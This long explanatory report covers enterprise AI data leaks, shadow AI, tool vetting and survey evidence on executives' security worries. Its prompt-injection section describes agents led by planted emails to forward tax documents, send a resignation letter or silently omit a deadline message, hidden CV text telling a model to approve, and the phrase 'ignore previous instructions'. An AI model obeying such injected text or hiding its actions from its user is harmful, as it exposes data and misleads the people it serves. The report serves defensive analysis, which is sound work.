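# Enterprise concerns about data leaks and adversarial attacks on AI systems, and how organisations vet AI tools before deployment

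## How AI tools expose a company's data and what vetting is meant to prevent

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. Companies use it to draft letters, write programs, search their own records and answer customers. An AI tool is any product that contains such software, whether the company bought it, built it or switched it on inside office programs it already had. The tool's supplier often rents the underlying model from another company.

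An AI tool is more useful when it can read more of a company's documents, but it can also expose more data. A data leak is the exposure of confidential or personal data to someone with no right to it, by accident or through an attack. Leaks were the top concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), cited by 34% of respondents, ahead of attackers' growing capabilities at 29%. Many organisations now check an AI tool's security before they let staff use it, a practice called pre-deployment assessment, or vetting.

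A firm of 5,000 people might consider giving its staff an AI assistant. The assistant would read each person's mail and the firm's shared files, answer questions about them, summarise long threads and draft replies. It might later send the replies too, which would make it an AI agent, a tool that takes actions as well as answering questions. Most of the firm's sensitive data is in those mailboxes and folders, including salaries, contracts still under negotiation and passwords that someone once emailed to a colleague.

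### Three risks that headlines merge

A company's data may leak through ordinary use, without an attack. For example, an employee might paste a contract into a chatbot, or an AI assistant might show a trainee the redundancy plan.

Attackers may also use AI against the firm, to write more convincing phishing emails or to imitate the finance director's voice on the phone. The firm faces this risk even if it never buys an AI assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, warned in May that attackers now build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. The World Economic Forum calls this concern "adversarial capabilities".

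Attackers may also target the AI assistant itself, trying to make it misbehave or reveal data it can read, a risk the company takes on when it buys the tool.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses slightly different categories. Its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2025) put securing AI systems and minimising data leakage under one heading, defence against AI-enabled attacks under another, and organisations' use of AI in their own cyber defence under a third. The later draft profile names these areas Secure, Thwart and Defend. Grouping leakage with attacks on the tool makes sense for engineers because the same permissions govern both. It is less helpful for anyone weighing evidence, because carelessly pasting data into a tool and deliberately stealing it leave different traces and call for different remedies. Survey categories have the same problem, since an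 executive worried about careless pasting and one worried about theft can both tick "data leaks".

### How the data gets out

The simplest way for data to leak doesn't involve an approved assistant. An employee copies a customer list into a public chatbot to have it sorted, and the list is now on another company's servers. Security staff use the term shadow AI for AI tools that people use at work without the organisation's approval. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advised companies to handle data shared with a public AI app much like any other suspected breach, by verifying the exposure, preserving evidence, containing the risk and working out whether they have a duty to notify anyone. If the example firm refused the assistant, these leaks could still happen and might become more common, since people who want help with a long document tend to find it somewhere.

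An approved assistant also sends data to another company, but under a contract. Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* describes how outside AI tools reach files stored with Microsoft. The employee signs in and consents, and the tool receives an access token, a digital key that lets it act as that employee and request files that the employee is allowed to open. Some tools fetch each file when they need it, and Microsoft's servers check the permission then. Others copy the files, or text from them, into the supplier's own index beforehand, which makes searching faster, but the copy can become outdated. If the firm removes an employee's access to a merger folder on Monday and the supplier next updates its copy on Wednesday, the assistant can keep answering from the folder for two days. With either design, the text leaves the firm's systems, and the firm's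 retention and auditing rules no longer cover all of it.

If a supplier also uses the company text it stores to train a later model, it creates a copy that is hard to delete, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text to outsiders. The contract and settings determine whether the supplier may train on the text, and terms for free consumer accounts are often less restrictive than those for business customers. This is one reason why text that is safe enough to enter into an approved tool can leak through an unapproved one.

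AI tools can also expose data to the wrong people inside a company. Microsoft says its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows users only what they already have permission to open. But in a firm of 5,000, someone will have shared a salary spreadsheet with "everyone" years ago, and it stayed private only because nobody knew where it was. An assistant that searches everything a user can open finds it in seconds when a colleague asks what the managers earn. Microsoft's guidance accordingly lists access to information beyond what a user's role requires among the risks of an unsecured rollout. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blames years of neglected permissions and argues that companies are wrong to treat the problem as one of AI governance. This is a fair account of the cause, but the same neglect did less harm before AI assistants made files easy to find.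 An assessment that examines only the supplier will therefore miss leaks that the firm's own permissions make possible.

In May 2026, Microsoft asked Copilot and three rivals to summarise a particular file. None of the four opened a file that the user had no right to open. The rivals did read a sensitive, labelled file that a company policy had blocked for Copilot, but this is unsurprising because Microsoft, which sells Copilot, tested them against a policy written to stop Copilot. It is harder to discount the result from a site whose access list excluded the user, where Claude Enterprise withheld the file but gave a rough summary of it from the surrounding search data. File names and snippets can also reveal confidential information, such as a merger.

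Services connected to the assistant, such as a calendar add-on or a travel-booking tool, may also hold tokens, and anyone who breaks into one of these services can use its token. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, mail and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

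### Prompt injection

The last way an AI assistant can expose data is through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the tool will read so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, an attacker who has an employee's email address but no password can send a message telling the assistant to find the tax documents and forward them to a given address. When the employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the assistant reads that message along with the rest and may follow its instructions as if the employee had written them.

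The tax documents are a hypothetical from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI also demonstrated an attack on its own browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. The user would soon discover that attack, but might not notice others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required the agent both to take a harmful action and to give no sign of it in its final answer. In one, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. All 13 models in the competition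 were vulnerable to some of the attacks.

Older software had a weakness that looks similar, and engineers found a fix. Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. A badly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the surname box can make the database return its contents. With a "parameterised query", the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never treats the text as a command.

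In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes text, with no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token from all of them. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application, both instructions reach the model in the same form. Developers can put tags around the CV, train the model to rank its real instructions higher, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but a filter that catches "ignore previous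 instructions" misses many other wordings, and tags create no hard boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) state the argument mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose a detector must judge, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely. The best possible detector errs with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best detector is still wrong 1% of the time. Overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "the" becomes the same list of numbers whoever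 wrote it. The proof is weaker for the deeper layers, which blend each word with its context, because Pant and colleagues assume overlap there without proving it. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of perfect prevention, so very low error rates remain possible. It does not cover designs in which a program outside the model decides which actions may go ahead.

Some suppliers now report low success rates for prompt injection attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own documentation for a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios,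 and Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on the same kind of external benchmark. On the Gray Swan figures, the choice of model changes the success rate tenfold, but choosing the more resistant model probably does not remove the risk for a firm of 5,000. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%, and at that rate one hostile email to every mailbox, which costs almost nothing to send, would succeed about ten times. Real mail may prove easier or harder to attack than the benchmark.

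David C advises limiting the damage rather than hoping for a cure. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with many rights that an attacker with few rights tricks into acting for him. On this view, a language model will always be open to such tricks, so it should have only the rights of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While a firm's assistant is reading a stranger's email, it should not be able to search the payroll folder or send anything out. That limits what hidden instructions can achieve, but some attacks don't need instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can also do harm through the details an agent passes to its tools. For example, if an invoice contained a false account number, an agent following only its user's instructions would pay the thief.

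### What vetting can and cannot affect

An organisation uses a pre-deployment assessment to decide whether an AI tool may go into use, and within what limits. In the example firm, the chief information security officer (CISO) would normally run it. Security staff examine the tool, lawyers and privacy officers read the contract, and administrators find out which folders are open. The department that wants the assistant has to accept whatever risk remains. David C insists that the people who own this risk need to know that no product will remove prompt injection altogether. If the firm cannot tolerate that risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

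The assessment can do the most to prevent ordinary leakage from the assistant. The firm can forbid training on its data, choose a connection that checks permissions at the time of each request, and clean up its folders before anyone switches the assistant on. The assessment can do very little about shadow AI, because nobody submits those tools for assessment.

The firm has only partial control over attacks on the assistant. It can pick a more resistant model, prevent the assistant from sending mail outside the company, and commission red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system with permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend red teaming, granting the narrowest permissions the task allows, rolling agents out gradually, and limiting them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads 5,000 mailboxes would already be hard to keep within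 that last limit. The agencies also acknowledge that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them difficult to assess fully before deployment.

Vetting AI tools does little to stop attackers who use AI to write phishing emails, the worry that 29% of the World Economic Forum's respondents put first. These attackers will target a company whether or not it adopts an AI assistant, and stopping them takes other defences, such as a telephone call before any large payment. Vetting matters here only because a phisher who takes over an employee's account could use the assistant to quickly search everything that account can open.

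### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Six kinds of evidence bear on how serious these risks are and how well vetting works.

| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What executives or staff report | Fear is not frequency, and a "yes" to having a process leaves its quality open |
| Telemetry (automatic records of what users or systems did) | Behaviour, without reliance on memory | It covers one company's customers, often a company that sells protection, and counts events more easily than harm |
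| Guidance documents | What agencies and standards bodies advise | Advice does not show that anyone follows it, or that it works |
| Controlled tests | How often attacks succeed under known conditions | The conditions differ from real use, and results age with each new model |
| Published reviews | What an organisation found in a named tool | They cover one version and one set-up, and the reviewer chooses what to publish |
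| Incident reports | What went wrong in a real case | Undiscovered and undisclosed cases are missing, so they give no rate |

Controlled tests are the easiest to misread because they produce exact numbers. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger writing to the example firm would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as the frequency of real attacks.

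## What executives say worries them most about AI security

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, data leaks overtook attackers' growing capabilities as the leading worry about generative AI. A year earlier, 47% of respondents chose attackers' capabilities and 22% chose leaks. The Forum produces the survey with Accenture, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. How well this change reflects companies' fears depends on who answered, what each option covered and how many options each person could choose.

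### Who answered the Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum ran its questionnaire from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and received 873 responses from 99 countries. It used eight background questions to exclude people who did not qualify, which left 804 respondents in 92 countries. They included 316 CISOs, 105 chief executives (CEOs) and 123 other top executives, such as chief risk officers. The other 260 or so included academics, people from civil society and public-sector security leaders. About two-thirds of the respondents were senior executives, and CISOs outnumbered CEOs by three to one.

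The World Economic Forum gives no response rate and describes no random selection in its account of the survey's methods. It thanks 14 organisations for their help with the survey, including ISC2 (a professional body for security staff), the Cloud Security Alliance, Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority and Smart Africa. Most respondents probably heard of the survey through bodies like these or the Forum's own networks, where people think about security more than most managers do. A small firm with no security chief had little chance of taking part, so the percentages describe a well-connected group rather than all companies.

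Earlier editions drew on far fewer people. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) used 321 of the 409 responses that the Forum collected from 57 countries between 2 September and 11 October 2024. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024* (2024) used answers from 199 qualified respondents, collected between June and October 2023. Nothing suggests that the Forum surveyed the same people each year, so a change between editions could come from changed opinions, different respondents, or both.

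A change in the share of CEOs among respondents could not have produced the 12-point rise in concern about data leaks since the previous edition. In the Forum's 2026 figures, 30% of CEOs chose data leaks, against 34% of all respondents, so even a sample made up entirely of CEOs would have come out only four points lower. The wider spread of countries is harder to discount, because the Forum does not break this question down by region.

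### Three years of answers

The Forum's chart of the top concern about generative AI covers three editions. Each edition appears in January and reports answers from the previous year.

| Top concern about generative AI | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 21% | 22% | 34% |
| Advancement of adversarial capabilities | 46% | 47% | 29% |
| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 9% | 5% | 13% |
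| Increased complexity of security governance | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Software supply chain and code development risks | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Legal concerns over intellectual property and liability | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Qualified respondents | 199 | 321 | 804 |

Nearly all of the movement happened between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. If the respondents are treated as a random sample, which overstates the survey's precision, the 12-point rise in concern about data leaks has a 95% margin of error of roughly six points either way. The 18-point fall in concern about adversarial capabilities is larger still, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for either change. The five-point lead of leaks over adversarial capabilities in 2026 is much less certain. It amounts to some 40 of the 804 respondents, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to ten points. It is safer to say that concern about leaks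 has caught up with concern about attackers' capabilities than that it has clearly passed it.

The World Economic Forum reports that, in a group of 105 CEOs, 30% named data leaks and 28% named adversarial capabilities, a difference of about two people. The Forum fairly describes both as standing out clearly above the other concerns, since the next most common answer, the security of AI systems themselves, had 15%.

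That third answer, the closest on the list to attacks on a company's own AI tools, also grew in the full sample, from 5% in 2025 to 13% in 2026. The growth looks less dramatic beside the 2024 figure of 9%, and 5% of the 2025 sample was only about 16 people. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The chart's 2025 column adds up to 97%. The original 2025 report did not list this answer separately but combined it with supply-chain and legal risks under "Others", at 17%, whereas the later chart gives the same three answers a total of 15%. The 2024 report originally put leaks at 20% and the security of AI systems at 8%, each a point lower than in the later chart. These discrepancies are too small to reverse a trend, but they make differences of a point or two unreliable. The three answers in "Others" totalled 24% in 2026, so the group rose whichever earlier figure is right.

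The shares of respondents who chose leaks and the security of AI systems add up to 27% in the 2025 edition and 47% in the 2026 edition. This total is a rough measure of concern about harm from a company's own AI tools. A likely reason for the increase is that more respondents had such tools in their own offices by autumn 2025, whereas a year earlier generative AI was mainly something that criminals might use against them. The Forum did not ask respondents why they chose as they did, so this is a guess.

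### What the answers on the list covered

The World Economic Forum's examples of "adversarial capabilities" are phishing, malware development and deepfakes, so the phrase refers to criminals who use AI as a tool. In machine-learning research, an "adversarial" attack usually means an attempt to fool a model. The fall from 47% to 29% is therefore not evidence that people have become less worried about attacks on AI systems, and the share choosing the one answer that mentions those systems rose.

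The Forum defines "data leaks" narrowly. Its chart describes them as exposure of personal data through generative AI, and the 2024 edition used the more technical "personally identifiable information". Read literally, that covers a customer list or a payroll file but not source code, a bid price or merger plans, which may be what a chief executive most wants to protect. Yet the Forum's commentary refers to exposure of proprietary data when discussing the CEOs' answers, and to sensitive data when discussing the whole sample. Many respondents probably took "data leaks" in the broad sense and ignored the explanation in brackets. There is no way to tell how many did, so the 34% is a poor guide to how worry divides between privacy and trade secrets.

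Some incidents fit two answers. If a prompt injection makes an assistant forward the tax documents, the result is a data leak and the cause is a failure in the security of the AI system. A lawyer might describe the incident as a data leak, while an engineer might describe it as a security failure. This overlap may partly explain the relatively small share for the security of AI systems, since people tend to name the harm they fear before its mechanism.

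The number of answers allowed matters as much as their wording. The shares in each edition add up to about 100%, so each respondent gave one top concern, and one answer's share can rise only if another's falls. A CISO might rate her worry about AI-written phishing at eight out of ten in both years, while her worry about leaks rises from seven to nine. Her answer would move from "adversarial capabilities" to "data leaks", and the chart would show a fall in concern about attackers even though her own had not changed.

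The Forum describes attention as "pivoting" from attackers' use of AI towards the exposure of data. Data exposure does now come first among executives' worries, but other answers in the same survey suggest that they are still concerned about attackers. 77% of respondents said that fraud and phishing had increased over the past year, and almost nobody said that they had decreased. CEOs put fraud and phishing at the top of their list of cyber risks.

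Small changes in the question seem to have mattered less. In 2023 the Forum asked what concerned people most about generative AI's "impact on cyber", which might have led them to think of attackers. A year later it asked which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concerned them most. The share for adversarial capabilities barely moved, from 46% to 47%, and the Forum kept the later wording essentially unchanged for the edition in which the share fell.

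### The 87% and the 94%

Two larger percentages from the 2026 edition have travelled further than the 34%, and both are easy to misread.

The World Economic Forum asked survey respondents whether each of seven cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same. For AI-related vulnerabilities, 87% answered "increased" and 13% chose the neutral answer. Fraud and phishing followed at 77%, supply chain disruption at 65%, the exploitation of software vulnerabilities at 58% and ransomware at 54%. The Forum writes that 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but it didn't ask respondents which risk was growing fastest.

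These numbers measure how many people thought each risk had grown, not how fast it grew. A respondent who thought that AI vulnerabilities had grown slightly and fraud had exploded would have answered "increased" to both and counted equally towards the 87% and the 77%. AI vulnerabilities were the risk that the most people thought had grown. The claim that they grew fastest has spread anyway, for example in the FM magazine headline *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk*. The chart also doesn't define "AI vulnerabilities". Some people may have thought of flaws in their own AI tools and others of the new dangers that AI brings in general, so the 87% can't be read as a measure of either one.

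The other figure is the share of respondents who named AI as an influence on cybersecurity over the coming year. The World Economic Forum reported 66% in its 2025 edition and 94% in its 2026 edition, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the question format changed. The 2025 answers add up to 101%, which fits one choice per person with some rounding. In 2026, respondents could select up to three technologies, and the answers add up to 250%.

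The other technologies on the list make the effect plain.

| Technology expected to affect cybersecurity most | 2025 edition (one choice) | 2026 edition (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 66% | 94% |
| Cloud technologies | 11% | 61% |
| Quantum technologies | 4% | 37% |
| Decentralised technologies, such as blockchain | 3% | 20% |
| Satellite or space technologies | 2% | 9% |

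Quantum computing is unlikely to have become nine times as pressing in twelve months. The list of options also changed, with robotics added and the merging of office and industrial systems dropped. Presumably, everyone who chose AI under the old rule would also have included it among three choices, as would many who considered it second or third. The 94% is therefore consistent with a large increase in AI's perceived importance, a small one or none. The Forum also overstates the result when it says that 94% expect AI to be "the most significant driver" of change, because some of them may consider cloud technology more significant.

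The same edition reports that the share of organisations assessing AI tools before deployment rose from 37% to 64%. This claim is about what organisations do, so it raises different problems from a ranking of fears.

### CEOs, CISOs and resilient firms

To compare AI with other cyber risks, the World Economic Forum asked respondents which ones concerned them most for their organisation. CEOs put fraud and phishing first, followed by AI vulnerabilities and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. AI vulnerabilities were not among the CISOs' top three, which were ransomware, supply chain disruption and software vulnerabilities, in that order.

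The Forum suggests that CEOs are concentrating on financial losses and new threats, while CISOs concentrate on keeping operations running. That is plausible, since CISOs have to rebuild systems after a ransomware attack and fraudsters imitate CEOs' voices. Another possible explanation is that CEOs hear more about AI from their boards and the press than from their own security teams. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

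The CEOs' 2026 ranking is not fully comparable with their 2025 one, because two of its top three answers are missing from the Forum's 2025 chart of top risks. These are AI vulnerabilities, which the Forum describes as "emerging" in second place, and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, which came third for both groups in 2026. Neither could have ranked in 2025, however worried people were. That year, CEOs put ransomware first, fraud second and supply chain disruption third. Fraud's rise above ransomware among CEOs is better supported, because both answers were available in both years, although the new options may have taken more votes from one than from the other.

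The Forum then groups the CEOs by how they rate their organisation's resilience, or ability to withstand a serious cyber incident. AI vulnerabilities were the top concern among CEOs who rated their resilience highly. Among those who called it insufficient, fraud came first and AI vulnerabilities fourth. The Forum concludes from this that resilient organisations are more attuned to the risks of advanced technology.

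The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The CEOs rated their own companies' resilience, and the groups being compared were probably small. The Forum does not give their sizes, but the percentages it prints for them elsewhere allow a good estimate. Among the highly resilient, figures such as 78%, 52% and 41% match 21, 14 and 11 people out of 27. Among the others, 63%, 31% and 6% match 10, 5 and 1 out of 16. If those estimates are right, two or three different answers could have changed the order.

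The claim that stronger organisations worry more about AI holds for a few dozen CEOs, but not for the World Economic Forum's full sample in the same edition. Respondents from highly resilient organisations ranked supply chain disruption first and AI vulnerabilities fifth, while those from moderately and insufficiently resilient organisations ranked AI vulnerabilities fourth. All three groups ranked AI vulnerabilities below fraud, ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws.

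### Surveys with other respondents

The World Economic Forum's questionnaire closed in October 2025. The Forum notes that a month later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used AI at every stage, from reconnaissance to data theft. Such news might have pushed attackers back to the top of the list of concerns, so what security staff said afterwards is also relevant.

O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher and training company, ran its own survey in September 2026. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the results. The survey had 209 respondents, all security professionals, according to *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026). They probably filled in O'Reilly's web form titled *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, whose first question is about whether cybersecurity is part of the respondent's job. If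 so, the respondents were mostly self-identified practitioners, whereas the Forum's sample leaned towards people in charge.

Two security suppliers, Darktrace and BlackFog, have also published surveys. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026) described it in November in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*. Both companies sell protection and gain when buyers are alarmed. O'Reilly sells training, but it gains nothing obvious if leaks rank above phishing.

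| Survey | Who produced or paid for it | What respondents could answer | Data leaks | Attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | The Forum, with Accenture | One top concern | 34% | 29% |
| Markovic on O'Reilly's survey | O'Reilly | Several concerns | 49% | About 25% (AI-generated phishing) |
| Darktrace | Darktrace | Several concerns | 61% | Not among the listed concerns |
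| Mitchell on BlackFog's survey | BlackFog | Whether exposure had occurred | 47% had experienced it | Not comparable |

The rise from 34% to 49% to 61% down the table doesn't show growing anxiety, because percentages are higher when people can choose several answers. Darktrace's respondents chose more than three concerns each on average, so the percentages for its eight listed concerns add up to 332%, while the Forum's respondents could choose only one. Darktrace also reports that 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents, but that question was easier to agree with, since "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to alarm. Only the order of answers within each survey is worth comparing, and even that depends on which options were listed.

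In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, a chapter of the same report, exposure of sensitive data came first at 61%, followed by potential violations of data security and privacy at 56% and misuse of AI tools at 51%. The first two answers overlap heavily, as most exposures of private data are violations of privacy. The question concerned AI use within respondents' own systems and left out threats such as criminals writing phishing emails with AI, so the ranking doesn't show whether data exposure worries respondents more than those threats do. Only 19% chose the adoption of shadow AI by employees, although unapproved tools are one of the main ways sensitive data gets out. People seem to choose the outcome they fear far more readily than its cause.

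O'Reilly's survey is the better check on the Forum's because it offered both kinds of worry. Leaks through commercial AI tools concerned 49% of respondents, about twice the share concerned about AI-generated phishing. O'Reilly asked different people a different question after another year of AI-assisted attacks, and leaks still came out ahead. This supports the new ranking more strongly than the Forum's five-point gap does. However, the same share of O'Reilly's respondents worried about colleagues relying on unchecked AI output. The Forum's list didn't include that answer, which might have drawn votes away from data leaks.

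Attacks on the AI tool itself rank low in all three surveys. They were the top concern of 13% in the Forum's survey, and only 11% in O'Reilly's worried about prompt injection. In Darktrace's, 34% chose risks to the integrity of the model, such as tampering with its training data, though 49% chose software vulnerabilities in AI tools. Markovic reports that Loukides considers the 11% too low and cited research in which about one CV in a hundred contained hidden text aimed at AI systems, which is a lot for a firm that receives thousands of applications. His objection is reasonable, because suppliers can promise little about prompt injection. But the 11% may understate what people fear, because "prompt injection" names a technique rather than the harm a successful attack causes, which is often a data leak.

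O'Reilly's respondents were more specific about AI agents. They worried most about agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. These dangers are close to those the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described in their hypothetical purchasing agent, and a company can act on them before deployment. The finding is also more useful than Darktrace's 92% figure, which measures unease about agents but not what people would want changed.

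### Worry and experience

AI-generated phishing was the AI-related attack that respondents to O'Reilly's survey encountered most often, but it was not what worried them most. In the past year, 55% had encountered it, yet only a quarter listed it among their main concerns. According to Markovic, Loukides suspects that familiarity explains the gap, since staff regularly have phishing training and filters catch many of the emails before anyone reads them. On this account, people may rank a common threat with tolerable defences below a rarer one for which they feel unprepared.

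Executives' rankings are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often leaks or attacks occur. They are a better guide to where companies feel exposed and what they are likely to spend money on as a result. A board that reads "data leaks, 34%" as the probability of a leak would be misreading it, a mistake that a bar chart of percentages can encourage.

Even when a survey asks about events, the answers depend on what respondents can notice. Filters often log phishing emails, or recipients report them, but an employee can usually paste a contract into a public chatbot without setting off an alarm. Over half of O'Reilly's respondents said that co-workers put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools at least occasionally, though many of those answers must be impressions. Where company policy was comprehensive, 17% of respondents called shadow AI widespread, compared with 35% where it was basic.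 A good policy may well reduce the practice, but it may also teach staff to hide it, and security professionals who helped write the policy have some reason to believe it works.

BlackFog's figure of 47% has the same weakness, and BlackFog is a supplier with a commercial interest in the subject. Mitchell reports that among organisations that had suffered a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved. If that is even roughly right, organisations should worry about leaks from approved tools as well as from those that staff use in secret. But security teams can monitor approved tools, so incidents involving them are more likely to come to light. "Exposure" could mean anything from a salary file appearing in a colleague's search results to criminals obtaining a database, and respondents could answer yes without knowing whether any outsider had read the data.

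## What records show about data exposure and AI-assisted attacks

Companies that sell data-protection software can log what their customers' employees paste or upload into AI tools, including pastes that nobody else notices, and several publish totals. These totals leave little doubt that employees give AI tools sensitive data every working day, but two of the largest data sets differ about thirtyfold on how often.

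### How much of what staff enter is sensitive

The higher figure comes from Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which covers hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies in 2025. Sensitive data appeared in 39.7% of their interactions with AI tools, which include prompts and copy-and-paste actions. The average employee entered sensitive data into AI tools once every three days.

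The lower figure comes from Netskope, whose software inspects companies' web and cloud traffic. According to its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, the average organisation each month sent about 18,000 prompts to AI services and recorded 223 violations of its data policies. If both averages describe a similar organisation, that is about one violation for every 80 prompts (1.2%).

Most of the gap probably comes from what each company counts. Cyberhaven treats data as sensitive if the customer's own rules label it that way, and leaves out customers that label everything sensitive. Netskope counts only uploads that break a customer's policy. Suppose a law firm labels all client contracts as sensitive and lets its lawyers summarise them in an approved assistant. Every summary would add to Cyberhaven's count but not to Netskope's, because the lawyers broke no rule.

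Neither figure counts leaks. Some of the data included in the 39.7% went to approved tools under contract. Data-protection rules can block an upload as well as log it, so some of the violations Netskope recorded may have exposed no data.

Netskope's figures draw on millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK. Over that year, prompts grew sixfold while violations only doubled, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope argues that its count is too low because half of organisations have no enforceable data-protection policy for AI apps and can't detect a violation. That is a good reason, but it would explain the falling rate only if AI use grew fastest in those organisations. The rate may have fallen because people who use AI all day send more short follow-up questions with no company data in them.

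The number of violations also varies widely between organisations. In the top quarter, Netskope counted 2,100 violations a month, committed by 13% of AI users, compared with 3% in the average organisation. A high count can come from careless staff or from thorough monitoring, so a CISO who sees many violations may be better placed than one who sees none.

The newest records are in the six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), which counted 38.1 million movements of data into and out of AI web applications in June 2026, up 80% from 21.2 million a year earlier. The share of employees using these applications rose much more slowly, from 34.2% in December to 37.7% in June, so heavier use by existing users probably explains most of the growth. Some of it may come from new Cyberhaven customers, since the update gives totals rather than tracking a fixed group of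 companies. Cyberhaven published no new figure for the share of data that was sensitive.

The update also covers AI programs that run on employees' work computers. User numbers across Claude Desktop, ChatGPT Desktop and Microsoft Copilot's desktop version rose 43.2% between January and June. These programs can read local files and act on them, so data can reach a model without anyone pasting it. Counts of pastes and uploads will therefore leave out a growing part of the data AI tools take in.

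All of these records come from organisations that have bought data-protection software, and those organisations are probably more careful than most. The records also cover only work devices or company traffic, so they usually miss questions that employees type into their own phones.

### Which data goes in, and through whose account

In Netskope's data, source code accounts for 42% of the violations, followed by regulated data, such as personal, financial and health information, at 32% and intellectual property at 16%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools data from almost a hundred contributors, includes 858,440 policy alerts about AI tools. Source code was again the most common type of data, by far, ahead of images and structured data. Research and technical documents made up 3.2%.

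Cyberhaven sorted everything that employees entered, whether or not a rule forbade it. Code made up only 8.3%, behind sales material at 14.5% and research at 10.7%. Code's share may be larger in violation counts partly because software recognises code more easily than, say, a paragraph about the lowest price a company would accept. Those counts may therefore exaggerate code's share and understate that of commercial secrets.

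The World Economic Forum's questionnaire described data leaks as exposure of personal data. In Netskope's figures, code and intellectual property account for 58% of violations, so a company that prepared only for leaks of personal data would overlook most of them.

The risk of exposure depends on the account as well as the data, because an employer can't control the retention or training settings of an employee's personal account. Netskope, Verizon and Cyberhaven all measured how much AI use goes through personal accounts. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) also reports a measurement, in its summary of research by Akamai, a security company that has bought the browser-security firm LayerX.

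| Source | What the percentage describes | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope | AI users who used a personal account at all | 47% |
| Verizon | AI users on company devices with non-corporate accounts | 67% |
| Gomez | Workplace AI conversations | Nearly half |
| Cyberhaven | Use of each tool | Gemini 25%, ChatGPT 32%, Claude 58%, Perplexity 61% |

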